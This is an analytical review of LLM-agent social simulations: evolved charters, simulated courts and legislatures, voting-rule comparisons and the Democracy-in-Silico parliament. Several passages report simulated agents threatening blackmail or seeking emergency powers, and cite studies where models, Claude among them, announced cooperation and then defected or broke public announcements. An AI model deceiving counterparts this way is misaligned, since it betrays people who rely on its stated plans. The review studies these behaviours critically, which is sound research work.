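The winning text had seven rules in order of priority. An agent carrying something its team needed had to deposit it at once. It also had to deposit more than its lowest-depositing teammate, because the Overseer would eliminate the lowest depositor. Its next priorities were to gather whatever was needed, head for whatever its team was shortest of, and give surplus to nearby teammates. It should broadcast a message only if it found at least two needed resources on one square. It should not attack or steal unless attacked in the same turn. The charter's stated reason for this last rule was "Minimizing conflict protects score."

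The text this search produced is closer to a strategy guide than a constitution, because the search kept whatever wording raised the score, regardless of why it worked or whether it would work elsewhere. The agents' near-silence is an example. Kumar and colleagues argue that agents with the same precise rules can predict one another and don't need to talk. That may be right, but sending a message in this world also used a turn that the agent could have spent gathering, and the teams had little to decide together, unlike a legislature, where most of the work is talking.

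The score also left out most of what people want from a constitution. The Overseer removed four agents under every charter, so every charter that prevented killing ended with two survivors, which added 0.1 to its score. The remaining differences between these charters came almost entirely from building. No charter could abolish the Overseer or protect the weakest agent without exposing another to removal, and each agent's best strategy was to stay ahead of a teammate.

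The comparison with Claude's charter was uneven. Claude was given a description of the game without the scoring formula and was told there was no explicit winner. The model that revised the charters was given the scores and prompted to consider whether agents were wasting turns. The researchers' settings also list a single random seed, so the evolved charter may have had the advantage of being tested on the map it evolved on. Testing it on new maps, with free messages or without the Overseer, would show how much of its advantage carries over.

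The program must also differ from its published description, because the reported completion rate of 91% is impossible under the published rules. With the Overseer's eliminations, the agents have at most 180 turns between them. Each gathering action yields one unit, so the agents could collect at most 180 of the 300 units needed, even if nobody spent a turn moving or depositing. Perhaps one action actually gathers several units. Claude's prompt also said that an agent could carry one resource at a time, whereas the published specification gives unlimited carrying capacity. An automatic search can exploit an undocumented feature like this without anyone noticing, and the result will look like a discovery about cooperation.

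The experiment complicates the lesson of the Cournot market. Under the "harmless" charter, agents never attacked or stole, even though eliminating a rival could have saved them. Perhaps a stated rule works better when it forbids an action the agent can recognise and avoid, such as "attack", than when it forbids a pattern spread over many rounds, such as market division. But the researchers did not test agents without a charter, which might have been just as peaceful.

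### Who makes the law, and whether anyone carries it out

In both experiments, the agents lived under rules that came from outside. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a town in which the law could change in response to disputes. A company tried to maximise its profit, and three workers tried to protect their pay, hours and safety. The workers could negotiate, strike, sabotage or sue. A separate language model acted as the legislature, reviewing lawsuits and adding or amending laws to close gaps. Other models judged the cases and set the penalties, and a "Game Master" model worked out the consequences of everyone's actions.

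Language models, rather than fixed code, mostly carried out the law in this town. That is a reasonable way to handle laws written in ordinary language, and it makes the judge's and Game Master's prompts as much a part of the institution as the laws. Over six runs per condition, the workers' average welfare was 67.5 with an evolving legal system and 58.8 with none.

In another condition, the program represented corruption by reversing, with a probability of 0.7, any ruling or law that favoured the workers. The program therefore built in the workers' courtroom losses, but the change in how often each side sued was a real finding. The workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run, compared with 7 in the uncorrupted town, while the company's lawsuits rose from 0.8 to 4.3. The models evidently adjusted to which side was winning.

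In another part of the study, Wang and colleagues gave 10,000 agents a single choice, such as whether to steal a luxury handbag. Simulated crime fell as the prompt described harsher punishments, and in the country they report in most detail, it reached zero once the prompt said serious consequences were likely. No agent was punished, so the experiment measures how a model responds to a description of the law.

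In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), the agents made the law themselves. Over five rounds, each agent read a legal dilemma about AI, proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points, and a tie earned 5. The program enforced the voting procedure and the points, but it never applied a winning rule to anyone, so an agent that voted for a harsh liability law could not be sued under it.

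The experiment can still show how models vote. In groups of ten different models, no model voted for its own proposal more than 44% of the time on average, whereas Llama 2 did so 87% of the time in groups made up only of its own copies. A quarter of the 120 rounds in the mixed groups ended undecided. The experiment cannot show whether the agents write good laws, because nobody has to live under the laws and so they have no consequences to judge. Other researchers have closed this gap by letting agents write laws as code that the simulation then runs.

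### What a study has to disclose

If a summary says only that a society "had" a two-thirds requirement, readers can't tell which of the three kinds of rule it was. For each rule, the study should publish the exact words the agents saw and the code that implemented it, or say that no such code existed. If a language model decides whether someone has broken a rule, the study should also give the model's name and prompt. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues nearly meet this standard by publishing the full text of the prohibition, examples of the notices and a table of penalties.

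Assumed effects are the easiest to hide because they are often a single number in a settings file. The study should list every parameter that changes with the institution. If adopting the charter changes only the prompts and how votes are counted, a more stable society is a finding of the simulation. If it also changes the probability that a bill fails, the study should report that probability and show the results without the change.

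The logs should show how often each rule applied, how often agents broke it and what the program did about it. For the village, that means reporting how many procedural motions reached a vote and how many won exactly four votes. If none did, the two-thirds threshold never blocked anything, and any difference between the villages must have come from the agents knowing about the rule, from some other setting or from chance. Running the society once with the rule only in the prompts and once with it only in the code would help separate these explanations.

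## Comparing voting rules on the same electorate

A voting rule is one of the easiest institutions to enforce in a program, because the code that counts the ballots applies it exactly. But real voters and parties respond to the voting rule, so a comparison that holds them fixed and changes only the rule may miss much of the rule's effect.

### Four rules and 100 voters

Suppose 100 voters face three candidates. Forty rank A first, 35 rank B first, and 25 rank C first with B second.

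Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. A wins with 40.

Under instant-runoff voting, each voter ranks the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the voter's next choice. This repeats until someone has a majority. Here C drops out, C's 25 ballots all go to B, and B beats A by 60 to 40.

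Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The rankings alone don't determine the winner, because they don't show how many candidates each voter approves. If everyone approves only her favourite, A wins with 40 approvals, but if six of C's supporters also approve B, B wins with 41.

The D'Hondt method is a form of proportional representation, so it fills a parliament instead of picking one winner. It treats A, B and C as parties and awards seats one at a time. For each seat, it divides each party's votes by one more than the number of seats the party already has, and the party with the largest quotient takes the seat. With ten seats, the quotients are as follows, with the order of the seats in brackets:

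| Votes divided by | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 (1st) | 35 (2nd) | 25 (3rd) |
| 2 | 20 (4th) | 17.5 (5th) | 12.5 (7th) |
| 3 | 13.33 (6th) | 11.67 (8th) | 8.33 |
| 4 | 10 (9th) | 8.75 (10th) | 6.25 |

A and B get four seats each and C gets two. Any two parties together have a majority, so who governs depends on bargaining, which the count does not cover.

### Counting differently and voting differently

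The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in the 1950s that electoral rules have two effects. The mechanical effect is that different counting methods turn the same votes into different results, as in the example so far. The psychological effect is that people anticipate how votes will be counted and adjust their behavior. Voters may abandon a candidate who cannot win, and parties may decide not to stand. *Two-ballot versus plurality rule* describes Duverger's claim about parties as a tight link between the number of candidates and features of the system such as proportionality and runoffs.

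Under plurality, C's supporters can see that C is trailing and that A will win if they stay loyal. If 11 of them switch to B, B wins with 46 votes to A's 40 and C's 14, though six would be enough. Plurality then elects the same candidate as instant-runoff voting. Someone who compared only the mechanical effect of the two rules would conclude that they produce different winners, when in practice they might not.

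In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) work out when voters should desert their favorite. In their model, a poll reveals the current totals, and each voter assumes every other voter has a small chance of switching. She then considers the most likely way her own vote could matter. If two voters switched from A to B, A would have 38 votes and B 37, so one of C's supporters could force a tie by voting for B. Her vote for C could matter only after at least nine switches, so she votes for B, as do C's other 24 supporters. Weigel and colleagues prove that if both leaders are at least four votes ahead of every other candidate, every voter votes for whichever leader she prefers after a single poll. In the example, that gives B 60 votes under plurality, the same as in the instant runoff.

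Real people do something similar, though less uniformly. In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (1993), Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues ran laboratory elections with nearly the same structure. They set each voter's preferences by paying participants according to who won, and they made those preferences public. A majority was divided between two similar candidates, while a minority larger than either faction backed a third candidate whom the majority disliked. If everyone voted for their favorite, the third candidate would win. Polls before the election made that outcome significantly rarer, and a shared history of earlier elections also helped the majority unite behind one of its candidates.

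In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1996), plurality elections tended to narrow to two candidates, while approval voting often produced close three-way races.

In Brazil, cities with more than 200,000 voters hold a runoff for mayor if nobody wins a majority, and smaller ones use a single plurality ballot. *A regression discontinuity test of strategic voting and Duverger's law* uses this difference to compare the two rules and finds that the single ballot causes voters to desert third-placed candidates for the top two, especially in close races.

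### What ordinary software can and cannot work out

Researchers can compute the mechanical effect without a language model. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) presents electoral_sim, a free software package that places voters and candidates on a square map of opinion with an economic axis and a social axis. Each voter ranks the candidates by distance, and the program derives every type of ballot from the same distances. On an approval ballot, for example, a voter approves every candidate within a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest one. The program then counts the ballots under nine standard systems and measures how far each outcome lies from the point with the smallest total distance to all voters.

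One scenario splits 5,000 voters into camps of 55% and 45%. Plurality and instant-runoff voting produced the same outcome, 0.232 from the central point on a map one unit wide, while the best standard system came within 0.028. Instant-runoff voting did no better than plurality because too few votes transferred to the candidate in the middle. Mukherjee redrew the voters 200 times in each scenario, and the ranking of the systems was stable.

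These results clearly show how the rules count votes, but as Mukherjee acknowledges, every voter in the program votes honestly. Given the 100 voters in the example, electoral_sim would elect A under plurality every time, even if C's supporters had seen polls.

A programmer can make the voters adapt, but has to decide in advance how they do it. In *Geometric Comparisons of Electoral Rules Under Feedback* (2026), Mukherjee simulates repeated elections in which candidates move towards their supporters and voters move towards each winner:

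new position = (1 − η) × old position + η × winner's position + noise

Here η is the strength of the winner's pull on voters. Mukherjee proves that if η is the same for everyone and there is no noise, each election multiplies the variance of voters' positions by (1 − η)² under every voting rule. With η at 0.1, the variance falls by 19% per election. The rule matters only when the winner pulls distant voters more or less strongly than nearby ones. Any effect of the voting rule on polarisation in this model therefore depends on an assumption about how voters respond to the winner.

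Weigel and colleagues' model has the same limitation. It calculates desertion exactly if voters reason as modelled, but it can't be used to predict whether 3, 11 or all 25 of C's supporters would desert in a real town, and the winner depends on that number. Language-model agents would add something to the study of human elections if they could help estimate that number. If they only fill in honest ballots, electoral_sim does the same job faster, and anyone can check its results.

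### A referendum in Chicago

*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) simulated a referendum with 77 agents, one for each of Chicago's community areas. The agents chose among 27 transport packages, each of which set a sales tax, a transit fare and a driver fee at one of three levels. The prompts gave the travel times and costs that a conventional transport model predicted for each package. They also instructed agents to think through their community's disposable income, its spending on non-essentials and its access to places such as shops and hospitals.

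The researchers ran the vote with three types of ballot, changing only the voting instruction. Agents ranked five packages for an instant-runoff count, approved exactly five, or approved as many as they agreed with. With GPT-4o simulating the agents, a package with a 1% tax, a $0.75 fare and a $0.50 driver fee won all three times.

The type of ballot did change how widely the agents spread their support. Yan and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 if every vote goes to one package and about 4.75 if the votes fall evenly on all 27. Entropy was 2.739 for ranked ballots, 2.928 for five approvals and 3.565 for unlimited approvals, equivalent to even splits among about 7, 8 and 12 packages. Ballots that each list five packages cannot produce a spread below 5, so the ranked ballots, at about 7, must have been very similar.

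Yan and colleagues conclude that the outcome was not highly sensitive to the voting mechanism. This is true of their electorate, in which agents barely disagreed. Their averages over ten rounds of ranked voting imply that nearly nine in ten agents put the winning package first. That package would therefore have won a majority on the first count, without any transfers, and would also have won under plurality.

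The city was much more divided when its agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over ten rounds of ranked voting, a package with a 0.5% tax won six times and the package favoured by GPT-4o's agents won four. Changing the model changed the usual winner, which changing the ballot had not done. The three ballots would have been more likely to produce different winners among Claude's agents, but the researchers compared them only with GPT-4o, in a single round each.

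The experiment also could not produce the psychological effect. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a voter can vote strategically only if she has some information about the election, such as the current scores. But the Chicago agents voted independently and saw no polls, and nobody could withdraw or revise a package after a defeat. Yan and colleagues leave comparing the results with real communities' preferences to future work, so the referendum also cannot show whether Chicagoans would vote this way.

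### Model ballots beside human ones

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of voting rules on the same electorate, used the votes of 180 students on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich. It gave GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 the same projects and the same four types of ballot: approving any number, approving exactly five, dividing ten points, and ranking five.

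Kendall's τ measures how closely the collective rankings of the projects from two ballot types agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over all pairs of ballot types, τ was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. This means that two ballot types ordered a pair of projects the same way about 90% of the time for the students and 72% for LLaMA-2.

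The models also used approval ballots differently from the students. Students approved anywhere from 2 to all 24 projects, while GPT-4 kept to a narrow range around 5. In the example with A, B and C, approval voting elects A or B depending on how many candidates people approve. Agents that all approve a similar number could therefore easily pick the wrong winner, even if their rankings were perfect.

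*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) made a larger comparison, with more than 50,000 voter personas in 363 elections. The researchers measured consistency by checking whether two ballots favoured the same option in each pair. In a participatory budget in the Swiss city of Aarau, people were 97.1% consistent across ballot types, compared with 71% to 76% for the four language models reported. The models agreed with individual human choices 84.5% of the time in two-way US elections, but 28% of the time in a survey about the Aarau budget and 5.68% in the actual vote, both of which offered many more options.

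Collective results were closer to the human ones, particularly under proportional methods. Equal shares, one such method, gives every voter an equal part of the budget, which can be spent only on projects she voted for. Equal shares and a similar method averaged 69.9% agreement, well above the usual method, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Part of the advantage arises because equal shares funds many cheap projects that need little support, but most of it remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. Close agreement under a proportional rule may therefore hide many mistakes about individual voters. Majumdar and colleagues also trained a conventional neural network on the same personal traits, and it matched people slightly better than the language models did.

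Because of this inconsistency, an agent's apparent preferences may change with the ballot, and a researcher comparing rules may mistake the change for a response to the rule. But strategic desertion should follow a pattern that an agent merely confused by the new ballot has no reason to follow. Votes should move from the trailing candidate to a leading one, more under plurality than under approval voting, and the shift should depend on voters knowing who is trailing.

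### The order of the list

Yang and colleagues also showed the models the 24 projects in reverse order. LLaMA-2's new collective ranking was slightly negatively correlated with its old one (τ = −0.2). GPT-4 was less affected by the reversed list, but when the researchers kept the order and reversed only the projects' ID numbers, some of its least popular projects rose sharply. Neither model simply favoured the top of the list. The researchers had no data on how the students would have responded to a different order.

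Newer models seem less affected by the order of options, with exceptions. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten options in 2,182 dilemmas. Position had a negligible effect overall, though the models picked the first option somewhat too often. Position matters more in long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which offered up to 160 options, choices clustered near the start of the list, even when the numbering ran backwards.

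The form of the question can also reverse a model's bias towards answers listed first or last. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order effects were mostly small, but GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first-listed answer by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view freely and towards the last-listed by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. With such a model, switching from a yes-or-no ballot to an open one could change the result even if the agents' preferences stayed the same.

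The order in which options are listed also affects people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports more position bias among humans choosing independently than among AI agents. In the 1993 laboratory elections, the winner was usually whichever of the majority's two candidates came first on the poll and the ballot, probably because the order gave the majority's voters a way to coordinate. Shuffling the list separately for every agent in a simulation would remove that cue, so it seems better to show all the agents in a run the same order and change it between runs.

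### A fair test of the psychological effect

Researchers have barely begun to test whether language models vote strategically. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) found no peer-reviewed study measuring this in the way they propose. They designed a benchmark of 600 five-voter elections under five rules, including plurality, approval and instant-runoff voting. The model receives its true preferences, the rule and everyone else's ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could cast and records which ones would elect a winner it prefers to the one an honest ballot would elect. Such a ballot exists in half of the elections, and a ballot filled in at random does so 22% of the time. The researchers have published these baselines but no results for language models.

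Even a perfect score would show only that a model can find a strategic vote when it knows all the other ballots. Human voters have to rely on polls, memories and guesses, and some stay loyal to a candidate who has no real chance of winning. To test whether agents respond to voting rules as people do, researchers would need repeated elections, parties that adapt, and human results for comparison.

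Repeating elections matters because voters learn from past results which candidates are worth supporting. In *The Runner-Up Effect*, Anagol and Fujiwara (2016) found that candidates who came second in Brazilian, Indian and Canadian elections were substantially more likely to run in and win later elections than candidates who came a close third. Simulations in which agents vote only once cannot show this kind of effect.

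Parties respond to voting rules as well, so a simulation needs to let them change their platforms, merge or withdraw. Chin (2021) finds in *When Do Politicians Appeal Broadly?* that Brazilian candidates represent a more geographically diverse group of voters in two-round elections than in single-round ones. Kollman and his colleagues gave their simulated parties this freedom in 1997, but had to specify how the parties would use it. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language-model candidates publish a new tax plan every year, and the agents elect one of them by majority rule. This simulation has repeated elections and candidates who can adapt, but it can't compare voting rules because it uses only one.

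To compare agents with human voters, researchers could rerun the laboratory elections of 1993 and 1996 with agents. They would assign the same preferences, hold the elections with and without polls, and check whether the agents abandoned trailing candidates under plurality but kept three candidates in contention under approval voting. The prompts should explain the rule and the payoffs without mentioning wasted votes, so that the experiment tests whether agents vote strategically without being told to.

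One experiment would not be enough, because the human evidence is mixed. In *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, people united behind leading candidates about as much under a runoff rule as under plurality, contrary to Duverger's prediction and unlike voters in Brazil's cities. Agents could match one of these results but not the other, so a researcher should choose the benchmark before seeing what the agents do.

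A firm choosing a voting rule for its own AI agents doesn't need the human benchmark, but it still needs repeated votes and agents that can see earlier results. In small groups, the votes may also never settle. Weigel and colleagues show that this can happen when second and third place are nearly tied and all voters respond to the same poll at the same moment. In one of their elections, with only 21 voters, the poll results repeat every three rounds indefinitely. The leading candidate changes in some such cycles, so the winner would depend on when the program stopped polling. Under plurality, letting agents revise their votes one at a time avoids such cycles in standard models, given a suitable tie-breaking rule.

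## A simulated parliament under two constitutions

In *Democracy-in-Silico* (August 2025), Trisanth Srinivasan and Santosh Patapati planned to vary the voting rule for a simulated country's parliament, what its members may do, and how they debate. They conclude that a written charter and an AI mediator together cut power-seeking by about 75%, but the paper's own appendix gives several reasons to doubt this.

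### Seventeen agents and two crises

The country has ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The simulation lasts ten legislative sessions, with elections in the fifth and tenth. The citizens, legislators and media agent run on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and the mediator runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Every persona includes a trauma, a deepest fear, a hidden agenda and a set of triggers, which are words or situations that make the agent lose its composure. Srinivasan and Patapati print one example, a progressive legislator named Chen Chen. He is a former aid worker who helped negotiate a peace treaty in Sudan, then saw it collapse when extremists exploited procedural loopholes. He believes that only power matters, and he most fears becoming an authoritarian himself. Phrases such as "emergency powers" make him panic,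 and he may then call for "temporary" authoritarian measures.

These characters face two crises. In the fourth session, the budget falls 40% short. In the ninth, water runs low, and rumours spread that a council member is diverting supplies to political allies.

In one run, Chen's proposals grew harsher with each crisis. He began with a healthcare bill that included audits and protection for whistleblowers. During the budget crisis he wanted the treasury to move money without committee approval, and during the water shortage he demanded mandatory compliance under federal oversight. Srinivasan and Patapati describe this as psychological degradation under stress. But Chen's persona includes turning to authoritarian measures under pressure, so the change mostly shows the model following its persona. The researchers also based the persona printed in the paper partly on Chen's behaviour in the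 logs, so it was bound to match that behaviour.

### Two charters, with and without a mediator

The minimal charter has no principles and only four rules: legislators must follow the agenda, debate before voting, decide by majority and respect basic civil rights. The program records violations but rarely acts on them.

The principled charter adds six instructions to the prompts of the legislators and the prime minister. These agents should give the opposition access to the agenda, avoid procedural manipulation that favours incumbents, prefer proportional representation of voters' preferences, seek consensus and justify trade-offs, be open about rules and reasons, and put public welfare before their faction's survival. All votes and reasons go on the public record, and procedural changes need a supermajority. The program may also veto actions that violate the principles.

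Srinivasan and Patapati call this the "Constitutional AI" charter, after a method from the AI company Anthropic. Kumar and colleagues explain that the method trains a model on written principles, first with model-written critiques and then with reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The simulated parliament involves no such training. It applies its charter only through a prompt and the veto, so the experiment cannot show whether Constitutional AI works for groups.

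The legislators debate in one of two ways. In free debate, nobody moderates. In mediated debate, a mediator collects everyone's opening position, lists the concerns and the common ground, and drafts a compromise for the legislators to vote on.

The appendix includes a transcript of one free debate and one mediated debate, both from the budget crisis. In the free debate, under the minimal charter, a libertarian legislator hints that she has compromising information from seven states, and Chen threatens to release recordings of colleagues taking kickbacks. No bill passes. In the mediated debate, the mediator proposes a five-year tax on corporate profits, with tax credits for companies that create jobs, and the bill passes by two votes.

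The compromise contradicts itself, though it sounds far more reasonable than the threats. The mediator describes the bill as revenue-neutral but also promises to spend all the money it raises on reducing the deficit. A revenue-neutral bill raises no extra money, so the 40% shortfall would remain. Nobody in the transcript objects, and a count of power-seeking phrases would not detect the problem.

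### Counting power-seeking language

The experiment's main measure, the Power-Preservation Index, counts self-serving or anti-democratic language in speeches, bills and media reports. A rule-based program tags this language under eight categories, of which the paper names four: rule manipulation, opposition suppression, institutional bypass and emergency overreach. Each tag has a low, medium or high severity, and the program combines the tags into a weighted score.

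As an invented example, suppose a session has ten messages, and a low, medium or high tag counts for 1, 2 or 3 points.

| Message | Tag | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's move their motion to the end of the day." | Rule manipulation | Low | 1 |
| "Their party should lose its speaking time this week." | Opposition suppression | Medium | 2 |
| "The prime minister must act without a vote." | Institutional bypass | High | 3 |
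| Seven other messages | None | | 0 |

The total is 6, or 0.6 per message. If there had been twenty messages, with only these three tagged, the total would still be 6 but the average would be 0.3. Srinivasan and Patapati do not publish their weights or say whether they divide by the number of messages. This matters when comparing free and mediated debate. If the index is a total, a shorter debate has an advantage. If it is an average, a mediator who adds many polite messages can lower it without changing what anyone else says.

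A rule-based scan can also mislabel text. Depending on how the researchers wrote the rules, it might tag the statement "we must never bypass the legislature" and count a threat a second time when a media report quotes it. It might also miss a bill that quietly gives the ruling party control of the water supply.

### The results

The paper's table covers three conditions, all with plurality voting. Each figure is a mean ± standard deviation.

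| | Minimal charter, free debate | Principled charter, free debate | Principled charter, mediated debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 ± 0.21 | 0.92 ± 0.14 | 0.45 ± 0.09 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 ± 0.12 | 0.65 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.05 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 ± 0.08 | 0.05 ± 0.06 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 ± 0.09 | 0.61 ± 0.07 | 0.49 ± 0.05 |
| Policies enacted | 2.0 ± 1.0 | 6.0 ± 1.5 | 9.0 ± 0.8 |

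The charter halves the index, and adding the mediator halves it again. Both drops are large compared with the spread. The first, 0.93, is more than four times the larger of the two standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the table summarises several independent runs.

According to Srinivasan and Patapati, the parliament with a mediator also passed more than four times as many policies as the one with free debate. But the parliament with free debate had the minimal charter, so that comparison combines the effects of the mediator and the charter. When both parliaments had the principled charter, mediation raised the number of policies passed by half, from 6 to 9.

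### Missing conditions and missing runs

The published configuration lists twelve conditions, which combine three voting rules (plurality, D'Hondt and instant-runoff), two charters and two kinds of debate. The table reports only the plurality conditions, so the experiment provides no evidence about voting rules. Even the full results might have provided little, because the second election comes in the last session, when the winners have almost no time left to govern.

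The most serious gap is the lack of a condition that combines the minimal charter with a mediator. Without it, we can't tell how much the charter contributes when there is a mediator. If the index in that condition were 1.38, the mediator would lower it by 0.47 under either charter. If it were 0.45, the mediator alone would account for the whole improvement, and the charter would add nothing to a mediated debate.

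The appendix may contain one run from this missing condition. Srinivasan and Patapati present the mediated transcript as an example of the principled charter, but its file name specifies the minimal charter. The file name could be a mistake, but they report that the index for that session was 75% lower than in the unconstrained simulation, which is about the fall the table shows for the principled charter and mediator together. If the file name is correct, the mediator alone may account for the whole fall. However, the mediator in the transcript appeals to the principled charter, which it should not have had in a run with the minimal one, so either the file name is wrong or the two conditions were not properly separated.

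The number of runs is also unclear. The configuration specifies one seed per condition, and the file names of both transcripts end in "seed0". But the table gives a standard deviation for every figure, which requires more than one run, and the text refers to multiple runs.

The policy counts reported for the middle condition require at least five runs. A parliament enacts a whole number of policies, and no two, three or four whole numbers have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation that rounds to 1.5. With four runs, the closest possible standard deviations round to 1.4 and 1.6. Either Srinivasan and Patapati ran a larger experiment than the one in their configuration file, or the figures in the table are not what the text says they are. They list a "small number of random seeds" among their limitations but never give the number.

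### Results that the settings could produce

Some of the improvement may be built into the program, which simulates filibustering under the minimal charter by making some bills fail at random. Srinivasan and Patapati don't publish the probability of failure or say whether it also applies under the principled charter. If it were two thirds under the minimal charter and zero under the principled one, a parliament that would otherwise pass six bills would pass two on average under the minimal charter. That would produce the difference in the table even if the agents behaved identically under both charters.

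Mediation also has a parameter, a "mediator strength" of 0.6, which a comment in the settings file describes as how much the mediator dampens extremes. If the program uses this number to pull the agents' positions towards the centre, polarisation will fall regardless of what the mediator writes. The researchers also don't give formulas for polarisation, policy stability or citizen welfare. Welfare might depend on what the laws contain, or it might rise with each law that passes, in which case it adds little information beyond the count of policies.

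The mediator also brings a second language model into the debate. In free debate, legislators running on DeepSeek-R1 propose the bills while playing characters with traumas. In mediated debate, GPT-4o, whose role is to be conciliatory, drafts the compromise. The index covers bills as well as speeches, so it could fall simply because a different model wrote more of the text.

### What the charter forbids and what the index counts

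The principled charter tells legislators to avoid much of the language that the index penalises. It requires them to include the minority and to avoid manipulating procedure, and the index has categories for opposition suppression and rule manipulation. The charter also tells them to put public welfare before their faction, and Srinivasan and Patapati define the misbehaviour they measure as putting one's own power before public welfare. The fall from 1.85 to 0.92 therefore partly measures how well DeepSeek-R1 follows instructions about what to say.

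The paper reports only the combined index, but separate scores for each category would help show how far the charter's influence extends. The charter doesn't mention emergency powers, so if emergency overreach fell as much as rule manipulation, that would suggest the charter also affects behaviour it doesn't name.

A company that tells its AI agents not to sideline dissenters wants to know whether they comply. It can't rely only on what they say, because language-model agents often announce one thing and do another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six repeated games in which each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Where deception was most common, the agent's private plan already contradicted more than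 90% of the announcements it went on to break.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. In one, Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation. Checking only the messages would have missed both problems. A simulated legislator could likewise praise minority rights and then vote to postpone the election.

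Legislators in this parliament can rarely be caught out in this way. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, points out that the program does not carry out any consequences of the parliament's elections. Even when agents do write rules, a lively debate may not affect those rules. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) compared constitutional clauses that AI agents drafted before and after a debate, and found no significant difference in how far the clauses were from human texts or in how much they varied.

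### What the authors can fairly claim

Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge some of these weaknesses. They list simplified personas, stylised crises, a narrow choice of institutions, few seeds and a small population. They describe the index as a rule-based proxy that can miss subtle manipulation, and ask readers to treat the findings as indicative.

Their best defence is that they meant the simulation as creative work as well as an experiment. They call it a creative exploration of governance and a mirror of how language models perceive humanity. This wording closely resembles a call for papers and artworks on the theme of humanity from NeurIPS (2025), a major machine-learning conference, which invited speculative and poetic work alongside empirical research. Judged as creative work, the transcripts matter more than the table, because their vivid account of a legislature falling apart can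 suggest hypotheses that a researcher might not have thought of.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* distinguishes exploratory simulations, which need only modest checks, from simulations that claim to explain a mechanism or guide policy, which need much stronger ones. The parliament is a reasonable exploratory simulation. But Srinivasan and Patapati also conclude that their charter and mediator serve as "a potent alignment mechanism" and significantly reduce corrupt power-seeking. Those claims need the stronger checks, even if the simulation itself can be defended as creative work.

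The evidence still supports the narrower claim that principles in a prompt and a mediator in the debate change what such agents say. *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) independently supports the part about mediation. In its experiments, two agents with contrarian personas debated 100 topics with either a neutral moderator or one whose role was to build consensus. Under the consensus builder, the agents' final positions were noticeably more alike, and fewer debates ended with the agents far apart.

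However, the effect of mediation is easy to overestimate because language-model agents often converge without it. In another of Reza's experiments, two agents with different but less combative personas debated 362 topics under a neutral moderator. After three rounds, the average similarity of their final positions was 0.88, where 1 means the texts have essentially the same meaning. Opposing statements about the same subject can also score fairly high, so 0.88 does not mean 88% agreement.

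The simulated parliament provides no good evidence that a charter leaves simulated citizens better off, or that it makes agents less inclined to seek power when they can express the same aim more politely. Even the 75% figure applies only to characters with traumas, triggers and breaking points, which few companies would give to agents that do real work. The experiment is also weak evidence about human parliaments, because it doesn't compare its legislators with real ones, and adding a paragraph to a human politician's instructions doesn't make her less ambitious.

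### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would compare the two charters in debates with and without a mediator, using plurality voting in all four conditions. The program should count votes the same way in each condition, with no random filibuster, veto or mediator-strength setting. Researchers could add a veto later as a separate condition.

The mediator should run on the same model as the legislators. Researchers would also need to know whether the agents were responding to one another. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests whether simulated citizens change their views because of what others say or would change them without any exchange. The parliament could include a similar control, in which each legislator gets the same number of chances to revise its position but sees nobody else's words. Another control would replace the principled charter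 with an equally long text on a harmless subject, such as record-keeping, to check whether any long, solemn document would have the same effect.

The most important change would be to give the legislators decisions that affect the simulated society. The program could let them divide the water among districts, reallocate the budget, cut the opposition's speaking time, postpone an election or grant the prime minister emergency powers. It would carry out whatever passed and calculate citizens' welfare from the water and services they received, using the same published formula in every condition. It should also record failed attempts, since a legislator who proposes to cancel an election and loses the vote has still tried to hold on to power.

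*Human Values Matter* (2026) defines power-seeking as actions that mainly aim to increase an agent's control, influence or surplus resources beyond what it needs to survive in the short term. It classes actions that only keep the agent alive as self-preservation. In the simulated parliament, a legislator who secures enough water for her district would not be seeking power by this definition, but she would be if she took twice that amount and traded the rest for votes.

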